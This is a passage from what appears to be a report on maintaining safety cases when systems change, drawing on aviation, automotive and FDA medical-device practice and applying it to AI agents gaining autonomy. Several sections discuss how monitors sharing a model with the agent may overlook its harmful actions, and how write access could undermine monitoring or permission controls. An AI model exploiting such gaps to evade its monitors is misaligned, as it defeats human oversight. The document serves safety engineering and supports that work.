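Kokaly proves that a general version of the algorithm finds every element affected by a modification or deletion. The proof is by contradiction. An affected element that the algorithm missed would have to mention a changed part of the system, mention a part that the change affects, or depend on another affected element of the safety case. But the algorithm would find it through the links in the first case, the system slicer in the second and the spreading steps in the third.

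This reasoning holds only if the links and the slicer are complete and the original safety case was sound. If a link is missing, a claim that the change affects gets the same "reuse" label as one it doesn't affect. This error is worse than a needless recheck, which wastes some of an engineer's time, because it leaves an untested claim in a safety case that looks up to date.

Even a complete set of links may miss a dependency, because Kokaly requires a link only where an element of the safety case names part of the system. For example, the claim that reviewers reject harmful code depends on how much code they have to read, but it may not mention workload. If nobody recorded the workload as context, the algorithm has no link to follow to that claim when the workload triples.

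The proof also leaves out some effects of adding components. Step 3 can show that a new component affects an existing one, but no step checks whether the new component has created a hazard that requires a new claim in the safety case. Giving an AI agent a new tool adds a component, so the algorithm is weakest on one of the most common ways to increase autonomy.

Shahin and colleagues' version is even weaker on this point. Step 1 keeps only the links of elements that engineers have added, deleted or modified. A new component has no links yet, so if a change consists only of additions, step 4 returns nothing and the whole safety case is labelled "reuse". Both of their worked examples are modifications, so neither shows the problem.

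The result depends on the slicers too. In Kokaly's run, removing the audible alarm put G5 (the system can detect a failure in any of its subsystems) on the recheck list because G18 was in doubt. In Shahin and colleagues' second example, a change to the Alarm component puts G18 on the list but not G5. Their slicer traces a change from goals down to evidence, whereas the rules in step 7 trace it upward. Their computer-checked proof takes the slicers as given and shows only that the product-family version gives the same answers as the single-product one.

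### Reducing false alarms

An algorithm designed to catch every affected part of a safety case will also flag parts that are unaffected. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed 26 approaches published between 2000 and 2020 and found that they tended to mark more of a safety case as affected than was the case. Fewer than a third could automatically follow a change from one claim to the next. Engineers in industry were still doing the work by hand.

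Kokaly and colleagues propose six ways to make GSN-IA more precise. One is to link individual terms in a claim to the system, so that engineers can revise a phrase instead of the whole claim. In their example of removing a redundant switch from the sliding door, linking terms reduced the estimated effort from 48 units to 28. Another is to record which kinds of change matter to each link. Suppose the door's software could report "open" or "closed", and engineers add "stuck". A claim about what happens when the door is open can stand, but a claim about what happens when it is *not closed* now also covers "stuck". Similarly, giving an AI agent a new email tool affects the claim that it asks before doing anything irreversible more directly than the claim that it asks before deleting a file.

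A third refinement lets engineers skip rechecking a claim if either of two sub-claims would be enough to support it and only one is in doubt. Kokaly and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the loss of confidence in the claim. That loss could be serious for an AI developer that relies on several layers of protection, since the claim would keep its label while the number of sound layers fell from two to one. All these refinements also need someone to record more information correctly, and a mistake can leave a claim marked "reuse" when it needs a recheck.

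### How far a number can move before a claim fails

GSN-IA gives the same labels whether a component fails slightly more often or ten times as often. *Enhancing the Maintainability of Safety Cases Using Safety Contracts* (Jaradat, 2015) adds sensitivity analysis, which measures how much change a claim can tolerate. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a dangerous failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers assign each smaller failure a probability, calculate the probability of the dangerous failure, and see how far each smaller failure's probability can rise before the dangerous failure's probability exceeds its target.

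Suppose the brakes fail if their controller fails or if two valves both fail. The target is at most one brake failure per million hours. The controller's failure probability is 0.8 in a million per hour, and each valve's is 1 in 10,000. If the valves fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 in a million per hour, so the total is 0.81 in a million. The controller's failure rate can rise by only about 24% before the total exceeds the target, while one valve's can rise twentyfold. Engineers should examine any change to the controller closely but can tolerate a much worse valve.

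Jaradat records these limits in safety contracts, which state what a part guarantees and what it assumes about other parts, and connects the contracts to claims in the safety case. In one example from the thesis, an aircraft braking system must respond within 10 milliseconds. The contracts allow 4 milliseconds for the control unit, 4 for the hydraulics and 0.1 for communication between them. If the delays add up, the system has 1.9 milliseconds to spare. A slower connection that took 1 millisecond would break its contract, but the claim about the whole system would still hold. The later *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) compares such limits with data from the system in operation, so that engineers can notice when an assumption made during design no longer holds.

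Cârlan and colleagues rate Jaradat's technique as free of false alarms, unlike most of the others. It avoids them by describing every change as a change in the failure rate of some hardware. For AI, it would suit a safeguard whose failure rate the developer can measure, such as reviewers who miss a known share of planted faults. It suits a new tool less well, because the tool may introduce a kind of failure that isn't in the fault tree. An AI model's error rate can also shift with the task, so a limit calculated for one kind of work may not apply to another.

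### Evidence that software can check

Another approach is to store safety evidence in a form that software can search. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes attaching a manifest to each item of evidence, listing the inputs that produced it and their versions. If a manifest lists version 1.0 of a design and the current version is 1.1, the evidence is out of date. Software can also follow manifests backward. For example, if a life test supplies a reliability figure to one analysis, and that analysis supplies a second, a new life test casts doubt on both.

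In an example from Jaradat and Graydon, engineers simplify a truck's fuel-monitoring software by moving tasks from one thread to another. They update the claims about what those threads do but forget an earlier analysis showing that the software can't get stuck in an endless loop. That analysis lists the old design in its manifest, so a search for the old design would find the analysis. Jaradat and Graydon had not yet built or tested a tool to do this search.

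A version number shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by turning evidence and assumptions into measurements or logical formulas. Its example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses machine learning to spot obstacles and brake. The safety case claims that false alarms are a nuisance but not a danger, which is true only if a vehicle behind can stop in time. The paper expresses this condition as a formula stating that if the vehicle behind keeps at least its own maximum braking distance, the gap stays above zero until the front vehicle has stopped.

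Each term in the formula has tags such as "rear-agent" and "braking distance". If the factory raises its speed limit, an engineer can search for everything tagged "braking distance", and software can recalculate the formulas that contain those terms. If all the evidence is still valid after the change, the engineer updates the numbers in the safety case. If some of it is no longer valid, the team tries to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the change undermines the structure of the argument, people must rewrite the argument. Cheng and colleagues expect this when a vision system switches from detecting objects to semantic segmentation, which labels every part of an image, because the system can then fail in different ways.

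One prototype displays invalid evidence in red, but its creators did not measure how often it was right. Formulas could help with AI agents because the developer has to write down the conditions under which a claim holds. For example, the claim "Reviewers catch 95% of planted faults when they check up to 40 changes a day" is visibly out of date once reviewers are checking 120 changes a day. A claim that a model is not disposed to deceive its users is much harder to turn into a formula.

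### How engineers do this by hand

*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) reports interviews with 14 engineers at a company that makes industrial control systems. The engineers worked in Sweden and India on a product with more than a million lines of code, in development since the 1980s. Before committing a change to the code, a developer had to fill in a form listing, among other things, the documents the change affected and the tests to run again. The completed forms became a crucial part of the safety case.

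Borg and colleagues estimate that a developer spent 50 to 100 hours a year on these analyses, based on one a week taking one or two hours. That may be too low, because seven of the twelve engineers who gave an average time per analysis put it at four hours or more. Their estimates ranged from five minutes to two days, partly because they found it hard to separate the analysis from the rest of the work of fixing a problem.

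The engineers found affected code more easily than affected requirements, documents and tests. Three of the most senior complained of information overload. One engineer said of the completed forms, "I'm not sure whether my answers are true or not." The most frequent difficulty was motivation. Some engineers did not see the point of the analysis, and one described newcomers filling in the form just to move an issue along.

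The study covers a single company, and one researcher conducted and analyzed all the interviews. Still, it suggests that a completed form doesn't reliably show that someone has traced a change, and that software for tracing changes would help outside the code, where engineers struggle most. It would be hard to show whether such software improves accuracy. Borg and colleagues measured the time before a developer submitted a form and the number of later edits, some of which only corrected typing errors, and found both of these simple measures unreliable.

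### Why neural networks are hard to trace

In conventional software, an engineer can often link a behavior to a component because someone built the component to produce it. Nobody assigns behaviors to the parts of a neural network. Training adjusts the weights together, and the same weights may help a model both refuse a dangerous request and format a table. An engineer can therefore usually link a claim such as "the agent asks before deleting files" only to the whole model.

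Kokaly discusses a similar problem with cars. A claim that passengers will almost always survive a crash at 80 km/h is about the whole vehicle, so the algorithm lists it for rechecking after any change, even a new headlight color. If a developer retrains an AI model, the algorithm will likewise list every claim about the model's behavior, which is a reasonable precaution but saves no work.

If the developer gives the model more autonomy without retraining it, the model is not on the list of changed elements, and the slicer has to determine what the change affects. A new tool's output becomes part of the model's input, which could influence almost anything the model does. If the slicer includes this connection, it will put nearly every claim about behavior on the recheck list. Otherwise it will label the same claims "reuse", although nobody has tested them with the tool.

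One partial remedy is to link claims to test conditions instead of to parts of the network. Adapting Jaradat and Graydon's manifests, a developer would record the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, time limit and level of human review with each test result. This would catch additions that GSN-IA can miss, because a new tool creates a new version of the tool list. It would also raise many false alarms, because every change to the list would mark most results as out of date.

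A developer can also base a claim on something simpler than the network. Jaradat's thesis describes adding a safety kernel, a small and largely independent component, to the aircraft braking system. If no braking command arrives within 9 milliseconds, the kernel applies the emergency brake within the next millisecond, so the system meets its 10-millisecond limit even if the main software fails. For an AI agent, a developer could claim that a program blocks it from writing outside one folder, and engineers could trace that claim through ordinary code. The claim would hold only until the developer widened the agent's access beyond that folder. Engineers can also divide the safety case into modules to limit how much they must recheck after a change.

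Finally, a developer can look for missing links. Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some tests after a change, because the argument may have gaps. An AI developer could rerun a random sample of the tests labeled "reuse", and a result that changed by more than chance would explain would point to a missing link. Kokaly hopes to find links automatically, and a language model could suggest some by reading the safety case alongside the system's documentation. It would be safer to let the model add links than remove them, because removing a real link can hide a claim that needs rechecking, whereas a mistaken addition only causes an unnecessary recheck.

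## Dividing a safety case so that a change stays local

Engineers can limit how far the effects of a change spread through a safety case by dividing the case into modules in advance. The Industrial Avionics Working Group (IAWG), a consortium of BAE Systems and four other aerospace companies, tried this on a British military aircraft. Its members had found that, for all but the most trivial changes, what they paid to recertify a system depended on the size and complexity of the system rather than of the change. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, reports that for many changes the cost approached or exceeded that of the first certification, but gives no figures.

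These costs encourage engineers to save up changes and certify them in batches. An AI developer facing the same costs might give an agent a new tool, wider permissions and longer tasks all at once, and would then struggle to tell which change had caused a problem.

### Modules and contracts

The IAWG wanted the cost of recertification to follow the size of the change. Its method works as follows:

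1. List the changes the system is likely to undergo. The IAWG's list included new requirements from customers, crews and regulators, new ways of using the aircraft, repairs, and replacements for obsolete hardware. Engineers then narrow the list by likelihood, size, frequency, complexity and bearing on safety.
2. Draw module boundaries so that each of these changes falls inside as few modules as possible.
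3. Record what each part of the software guarantees, and what it depends on to keep that guarantee.
4. Write an argument for each module and link the modules with contracts, which match one module's dependencies to another's guarantees.
5. After a change, find the guarantees and dependencies it affects and re-argue only those.

One component's guarantee can depend on another's, forming a chain. Suppose a monitoring program is guaranteed to flag any file deletion by an AI agent within a second. That guarantee depends on a logging program passing on every action, which in turn depends on the agent having no other route to the files. If the developer opens another route, both guarantees fail, even though the monitor itself has not changed.

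When one module relies on a claim in another through a contract, engineers can respond to a change in the second module's argument by updating the contract and leaving the first module alone. If the first module pointed directly at the claim, they would have to edit that module whenever the argument changed. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) proposed a format for these contracts that lists the matching claims, along with the context and evidence that engineers have checked for consistency. For example, two modules may each have a sound argument but be incompatible because one assumes an operating temperature of 10–20°C and the other assumes 20–30°C.

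Kelly advises engineers to write contracts about outcomes rather than methods, and to ask for the minimum they would accept rather than the ideal. For an AI agent, a contract might require that reviewers catch at least 95% of harmful changes before they take effect. That contract could still apply if the developer replaced human reviewers with automated ones, whereas a contract requiring two engineers to approve every change could not. But human reviewers may also notice problems that nobody thought to put in the contract, and the developer could lose that benefit even if the automated reviewers met every term.

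### Local, non-local and architectural changes

Kelly sorts changes by how many modules of the safety case they disturb, an approach borrowed from software design. In Kelly's example, two applications, A and B, share an aircraft computer. The safety case has a module for each application, one for the interactions between them, and one for the system as a whole.

A *local* change affects only one module. If engineers rewrite application A but it still meets its contracts, they revise only A's module. In a *non-local* change, A also interacts with B differently. Engineers must then revise A's module and the interactions module, but they can leave B's module alone if the interactions module still supports the same assurances to B. An *architectural* change can affect most of the safety case. In Kelly's example, a change to how the computer manages memory could let the applications interfere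 with each other by accident, so all four modules may need revision.

Whether a change stays local depends on the system as well as the safety case. In *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, Bate and Kelly (2003) make the modular argument conditional on engineers showing that the parts of the system are separate. On a shared aircraft computer, each application runs in a partition with its own memory and its own slots of processing time. In *Generating and Maintaining a Safety Argument for Integrated Modular Systems*, Nicholson, Conmy and colleagues list eight kinds of change to such a computer. A change to an application within its partition is a good candidate for incremental certification. A change to the interface that all the applications use may affect the arguments about the whole computer, and some changes will still need full recertification.

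Nicholson and colleagues also recommend giving each partition spare memory and processing time. An application can then grow within its partition, and engineers need only show that it still fits. An AI developer could similarly leave spare capacity in human review. If tests show that reviewers stay reliable up to 40 changes a day and the agent makes 25, the developer can lengthen the agent's tasks somewhat without revisiting the argument about review.

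### What the trials found

The UK Ministry of Defence paid for the IAWG's trial. Engineers built a modular safety case for the software of an aircraft's mission computer while the project went ahead with a conventional one, so a failed trial would have done little harm. They showed that a modular safety case was feasible for this kind of computer, but not that it made changes cheaper, because the process for handling changes was still immature. Fenn and colleagues only assert the expected savings.

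The trial also revealed some drawbacks. As the number of modules grew, readers lost track of the overall argument, so the engineers nested some modules inside others and hid the inner ones from the rest of the safety case. They searched for dependencies by hand, which they judged adequate for the level of assurance they needed, but they thought riskier systems would require more formal methods. The extra analysis may not be worthwhile for a small system, or for one that its owners don't expect to change.

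In *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat applied the main steps to a system that estimates the fuel level in Scania trucks. They assumed one future change, a display of how far the truck could travel on its remaining fuel. To make room for it, engineers would merge the software that warns of low fuel into the software that estimates the fuel level. Six entries in the safety case needed attention: two safety requirements, the whole low-fuel module, a group of claims about internal connections, and two out-of-date items of evidence.

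These entries were spread over three modules, so the change was not local. The engineers had listed the change in advance, yet they had drawn a boundary between the two pieces of software it would merge. The six entries include no new hazard, although a driver could run out of fuel by trusting a wrong distance just as easily as by trusting a wrong gauge. Jaradat and colleagues checked for effects by hand and did not measure cost or effort, so neither trial shows how much modularity saves.

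Industry has been slow to adopt the idea despite the IAWG's work, according to Fenn, Wei and colleagues (2020) in *Making Modular Assurance Cases Work Using Structured Assurance Case Metamodel(SACM)*.

### Components that come with an argument

Modules also let a supplier write part of a safety case for a system it will never see. Rushby notes in *Modular Certification* that aircraft makers want the components they buy, such as operating systems, to come with a certification argument. The supplier can't argue that the aircraft is safe, but it can argue for claims that almost any buyer will need, such as that its operating system stops one program from overwriting another's memory. Kelly, in *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, compares this to selling prefabricated sections of a house, and compares the packs of raw evidence that some suppliers sell instead to a pile of building materials.

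In the car industry, ISO 26262 calls a component developed in this way a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down assumptions about the vehicle and designs the component to meet them. The carmaker must check that the assumptions hold in the actual vehicle. If they don't, someone has to change the component or the vehicle, or show that the mismatch is harmless.

Reuse requires a more general contract than maintenance does. Fenn (2013), in *Transferable Safety*, explains that the IAWG's contracts described the gap a component would leave if engineers removed it from a particular system. A reusable component needs a description that works in systems its designers know nothing about. If a second aircraft needs the same functions but has a faster processor, or its engineers use a different compiler, it isn't obvious which of the old test results still apply. Designers also tend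 to leave out conditions that seemed too obvious to record on the original project, though Fenn wonders whether too much context might be as bad as too little.

A frontier AI model sold to businesses is a component of this kind. Its developer tests it without knowing which tools each customer will connect or who will check its work. The developer could publish its assumptions, for example that a person approves every payment. A customer who wanted to drop the approval would then know that the developer's argument would no longer cover the customer's system. This works only if the customer reads the assumptions and has a reason to act on them.

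### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed about forty seconds after take-off in 1996. Its engineers had reused software from Ariane 4 in the inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's position and motion. The software failed to convert a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit number. That speed rose much faster on Ariane 5's flight path than on Ariane 4's. A backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way.

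Jaradat and colleagues suggest that the developers took the software's success on Ariane 4 as proof that it suited the new rocket, and concentrated on more complex parts. In contract terms, the software guaranteed correct flight data as long as the horizontal speed stayed within a certain range, which it always did on Ariane 4.

Dividing the safety case into modules would not have prevented this failure unless someone had also recorded that dependency. The software and its job had not changed, so engineers comparing the recorded contracts could have concluded that its module was unaffected. Kelly therefore wants every condition used inside a module to be visible at its boundary. This is harder for AI developers, because they don't know all the conditions that a model's good behavior depends on. An agent may have behaved well in tests partly because no task lasted more than an hour, and nobody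 would think to record that dependency until longer tasks went wrong.

### Modules for a frontier AI system

A frontier AI developer could start with five modules:

| Module | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model cannot carry out certain harms | Testers gave it tools and time at least equal to those in use |
| Disposition | The model rarely attempts harmful actions | Tasks and inputs in use resemble those in the tests |
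| Permissions | Software blocks every action not on a list | The agent cannot alter that software or borrow another account |
| Monitoring | Reviewers or programs stop a stated share of harmful actions | They see every action and have time to check it |
| Misuse safeguards | Users cannot easily obtain dangerous help | Users reach the model only through the protected service |

Some changes would stay local. If the developer replaces a monitoring program with one that stops at least as many harmful actions under the same assumptions, only the monitoring module needs a new argument. Giving the agent write access to a customer database would affect several modules. The developer must revise the permissions module, show that the monitors cover writing as well as reading, and check whether tests of the agent's disposition gave it a chance to do this kind of damage. The capability module can stay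 as it is if testers had assumed full access.

The same permission could also do damage through a connection that none of the five modules covers. If the database holds the monitoring program's settings, write access undermines the monitoring module's guarantee. A sixth module should therefore cover interactions, as in Kelly's aircraft example. This module would partly answer Feakins and colleagues' objection that dividing an AI safety case hides how the pieces affect one another. But someone still has to think of the interactions, and Kelly warns that when separate teams write the parts of a safety case, each may assume that another has dealt with a problem.

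### One model behind several modules

The same AI model may support most of the modules in the table. Its weights determine what it can do and what it tends to do. Misuse safeguards often rely partly on its training to refuse dangerous requests. The developer may also use a copy of the model, or a closely related model, to monitor the agent. Replacing the model would then be an architectural change, because it would put four of the five modules in doubt at once. The permissions module, which rests on ordinary software, might still hold, but only if the new model is no better at finding flaws in that software.

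Shared weights also make it unsafe for developers to combine the modules by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose the agent attempts a harmful action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and the monitor misses 1 harmful action in 100. If the two failures are independent, a harmful action gets through in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. But if both are copies of one model, the monitor may tend to overlook the mistakes the agent makes. If it misses half of the agent's harmful actions, the rate is 1 in 2,000, fifty times as high. Ariane 5's backup unit offered no protection for a similar reason. Each module's test results could still be accurate if the monitor was tested on harmful actions from other sources.

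Giving an AI system more autonomy does not change its weights, so the effects on the safety case should be easier to contain than those of a new model. Permissions and review have their own modules, and a developer can often identify which contracts a change to them affects. The effects of adding a tool are harder to contain, because the tool's output weakens the assumption behind the disposition module, and a monitor built on the same model may read the same output.

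A developer can make the modules more independent by building the monitor from a different model than the agent and by enforcing permissions with conventional software. But models from different companies may still miss the same problems if they learned from similar data. It would be safer to measure how often the monitor misses the agent's own harmful actions and put that figure in the contract between the two modules. The developer would have to measure it again whenever either model changed.

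### A structure that survives retraining

Driverless cars are a more encouraging example. Developers often retrain the neural networks that detect other vehicles, and writing a new safety case every time would be impractical. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a template called ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), which connects the safety of the whole car to the test scores of its detector. For each hazard, engineers multiply how often the dangerous situation arises by the probability that the detector makes a dangerous series of mistakes in it, and by the probability that such a series ends in a crash. They then add up the results for all the hazards and include an allowance for any they have not thought of.

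The paper works through one hazard, a stopped car ahead, for a vehicle with a top speed of 40 km/h:

1. In the worst case, a gap of 0.48 seconds in braking leads to a crash. The detector processes ten frames a second, so this is five frames.
2. A tracking program remembers a car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during the approach, which lasts up to 55 frames.
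3. In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of frames from crowded scenes. After allowing for sampling error, engineers use 6.7% and 11%.
4. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones. Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, that comes to about 1 in 10,000.
5. The engineers assume a stopped car at every intersection, one intersection every 500 meters, and a crash whenever there are 14 misses.

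The result is an upper limit of about one crash per 5,000 km. That rate would be unacceptable on a public road, but it rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions and is meant to illustrate the method. When developers retrain the detector, they run the new version on the same test frames to get two new miss rates, and software recalculates the figures that depend on them. The claims stay the same because they follow from the detector's task, which has not changed.

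The calculation also shows where more evidence would help. Crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of the estimated risk, although the detector did slightly better in them. This is because the test set had only 67 crowded frames, compared with 1,479 ordinary ones, so the allowance for sampling error was much larger for crowded scenes. If the test set had as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the miss rate stayed the same, the estimated risk would fall more than eightfold.

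Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses are not always independent. A detector that misses an unusually shaped car once will probably keep missing it, so the true risk could be much higher than the formula's estimate. They also worked through only one hazard and left the allowance for unknown hazards blank.

A frontier AI developer would have trouble filling in such a template because there is often no agreed way to tell whether an agent's action was a step toward something harmful. Engineers can check whether a detector missed a car by looking at the image. A second difficulty is that ISCaP handles the replacement of a network whose job stays the same, while an increment of autonomy gives an existing network a new job.

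The template can still accommodate some increases in autonomy. Longer or more frequent tasks raise one of the three numbers, how often a dangerous situation arises. Less human review resembles a tracking program that loses a car after fewer misses. If the tracker lost a car after four misses instead of nine, nine misses would be enough for a crash instead of 14. By the same formula, the chance of nine misses in ordinary scenes is about 1 in 100, some 900 times as high as before, with the same detector. The engineers would change one number and keep the argument. A new tool fits less easily, because engineers must add an entry for each new hazard before they can recalculate anything.

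## Approving planned changes in advance: medical software

Dividing a safety case into modules limits how much of it engineers must re-argue after a change, but they still have to re-argue the affected part each time. A medical device maker in the US can do much of that work before it makes the change. In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the maker tells the FDA which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then release each listed change without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

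The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 for devices that use machine learning, because their makers often want to retrain them on new data. The law firm Covington dates the first plans to 2020 in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in 2022. The FDA's current advice on writing a plan is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which keeps the three-part structure of the December 2024 version.

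### The three parts of a plan

In the description of modifications, the maker lists each intended change, the reason for it, and how the device should perform afterward. The FDA recommends listing only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining a model to make fewer errors, accepting images from more makes of camera, and improving results for a particular group of patients the device already serves.

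The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It covers four things:

- Data management: how the maker will collect new data, establish the right answer for each case, and keep the test cases away from the people training the model.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what prompts the maker to retrain it.
- Performance evaluation: the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance.
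- Update procedure: how the maker will install the update, inform users and watch for problems.

The maker must compare the changed device with both the original and the most recent version. If it compared the device with only the most recent version, performance could slip a little with every update.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device and explains how the tests address those risks. The maker also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, a retrained model and a new camera might each pass its tests but work badly together.

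### When a change passes, fails or falls outside the plan

If a listed change passes its tests, the maker documents and releases it without asking the FDA again. If it fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

Sometimes a maker can't follow its protocol. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The company needs a new submission even though its plan lists the change. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction.

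If a change falls outside the plan, the maker assesses in the usual way whether it needs a new 510(k). Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission, but the FDA focuses its review on what the maker has altered, as an assessor would with a delta safety case.

By law, a plan can't cover a change that takes the device outside its intended use. The FDA also considers most changes to a device's indications (the conditions and patients it is for) unsuitable for a plan, because it would struggle to judge their safety in advance. A plan for software that analyzes skin lesions can cover new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not a switch to a thermal camera. A plan for software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays can't cover adding detection of collapsed lungs, even if the new function is just as accurate.

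### A patient alarm, from plan to update

Another of the FDA's hypothetical devices is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's vital signs become unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original's.

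The FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points, so the maker must show that the new version detects more than 87%. The update then goes as follows:

1. The maker collects new patient data as the protocol specifies and sets some aside for testing.
2. It retrains the model on the rest.
3. In the test, the new version detects 895 of 1,000 episodes, or 89.5%. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 87.6% and 91.4%. False alarms have fallen significantly, so the new version passes.
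4. The maker updates the labeling, tells users about the change, records its analysis and releases the new version.

With only 300 test episodes, the same detection rate would have failed, because the lower limit would have been about 86%. Whether a system passes therefore depends on the number of test cases as well as the pass mark.

In another FDA example, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the maker unexpectedly finds that the software can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this, but needs a new submission because the plan includes no method for testing predictions.

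*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update, made under a plan approved in advance, to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original when tested on patients whose data wasn't used in training. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups.

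### How many devices have plans

Few makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). For 72% of those plans, the researchers found all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

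Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%. The samples are different, and the public records are also inconsistent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which covers devices listed up to April 2026, identifies 34 radiology devices with plans. For nine of them, the FDA's database and the device's summary did not match.

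The FDA cleared 22 of those 34 devices in 2025, so use of these plans is growing, at least in radiology. Most of the planned changes were retraining, compatibility with more equipment or improvements to the algorithm, all of which help a device do the same job better. The public summaries did not describe continuous performance monitoring or thresholds at which a decline would trigger retraining, though the unpublished plans may include them.

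### Listing an AI agent's permissions in advance

The EU's AI Act similarly lets a provider avoid a new conformity assessment for changes it defined during the first one, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

An AI developer, or a company that uses an AI agent, could write a plan for permissions. Suppose an online store's agent already pays refunds of up to $20 without approval, and the store's safety case covers this. The store expects to give the agent more freedom over the next six months, so it lists the steps in advance:

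| Planned step | Test | Pass mark | Withdraw the permission if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay refunds of up to $50 | 3,000 past claims for $20 to $50 | No wrong refunds | An audit finds a wrong refund |
| Work on a claim for a day instead of an hour | 500 long claims | Error rate no more than one point above that for short claims | Complaints about long claims double |
| Read a second courier's delivery records | 1,000 claims, each with both couriers' records | Same decision in at least 99% | The courier changes its record format |

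If the agent gets all 3,000 claims in the first test right, the store can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided future claims resemble past ones.

Fixing the pass marks in advance is as useful here as in medicine, because it makes it harder for a company in a hurry to launch to accept a disappointing score. Restricting repeat tests also matters, because an unsafe version can pass by luck. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing and the company tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

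The store also needs an impact assessment, because permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that reads customers' emails and can also change delivery addresses might send a parcel to a thief who writes a convincing message. Ten permissions make 45 pairs, plus larger combinations, which is a good reason to follow the FDA's advice and list only a few changes.

Medical practice is less helpful on when to withdraw a permission. The FDA suggests that makers consider criteria for returning a device to an earlier version, but only where applicable. The store can switch off a permission in seconds, but finding out that something is wrong takes longer. If the agent pays 1,000 refunds a week, 1% of them are wrong, and staff audit one in 20, they would find a wrong refund about once every two weeks. By then, the agent would have paid about 20 wrong refunds, and withdrawing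 the permission would not recover the money.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A change plan for medical software keeps the intended use fixed, so the tests that suited the original device usually suit later versions. Giving an AI system more autonomy often changes its use. The FDA's closest example is a version of the skin-lesion software that patients would use on their own, although the maker designed the software for health care providers. The maker needs a new submission for this version because removing the provider introduces many risks that the plan didn't consider.

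By that standard, the store could not have used a plan to move from proposing refunds to paying them. It would have had to assess that step in full, and could have used a plan only afterward, to raise the limit. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA similarly proposes to rate risk partly by how independently software acts, from offering information to acting without supervision, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The discussion paper is a request for comments and doesn't set policy.

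Tests fixed in advance can also miss behavior that nobody foresaw. A $50 limit might attract fraudsters who ignored a $20 one, and past claims would not include theirs. An agent that works on a claim all day might start promising customers discounts it can't authorize, which a count of wrong refunds would not detect. The FDA recognizes this difficulty with generative AI. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes its concern that the range of inputs and outputs may be "too large for such testing to be practical".

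The FDA raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward, according to Crowell &amp; Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). For an AI agent, that would be reasonable only where the company can detect the harm quickly and repair it.

An agent's tests may also be harder to score. Radiologists can usually agree on whether a feeding tube is in the right place, but a company may use a second AI model to judge thousands of the agent's decisions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. It proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change that an AI judge selected. A plan for an agent could require people to check a sample of the judge's scores before anyone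 relies on them.

The store probably rents its model from a developer, who may replace it at any time. Covington reports that the FDA is asking how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. A plan for an agent should therefore specify which model version it covers.

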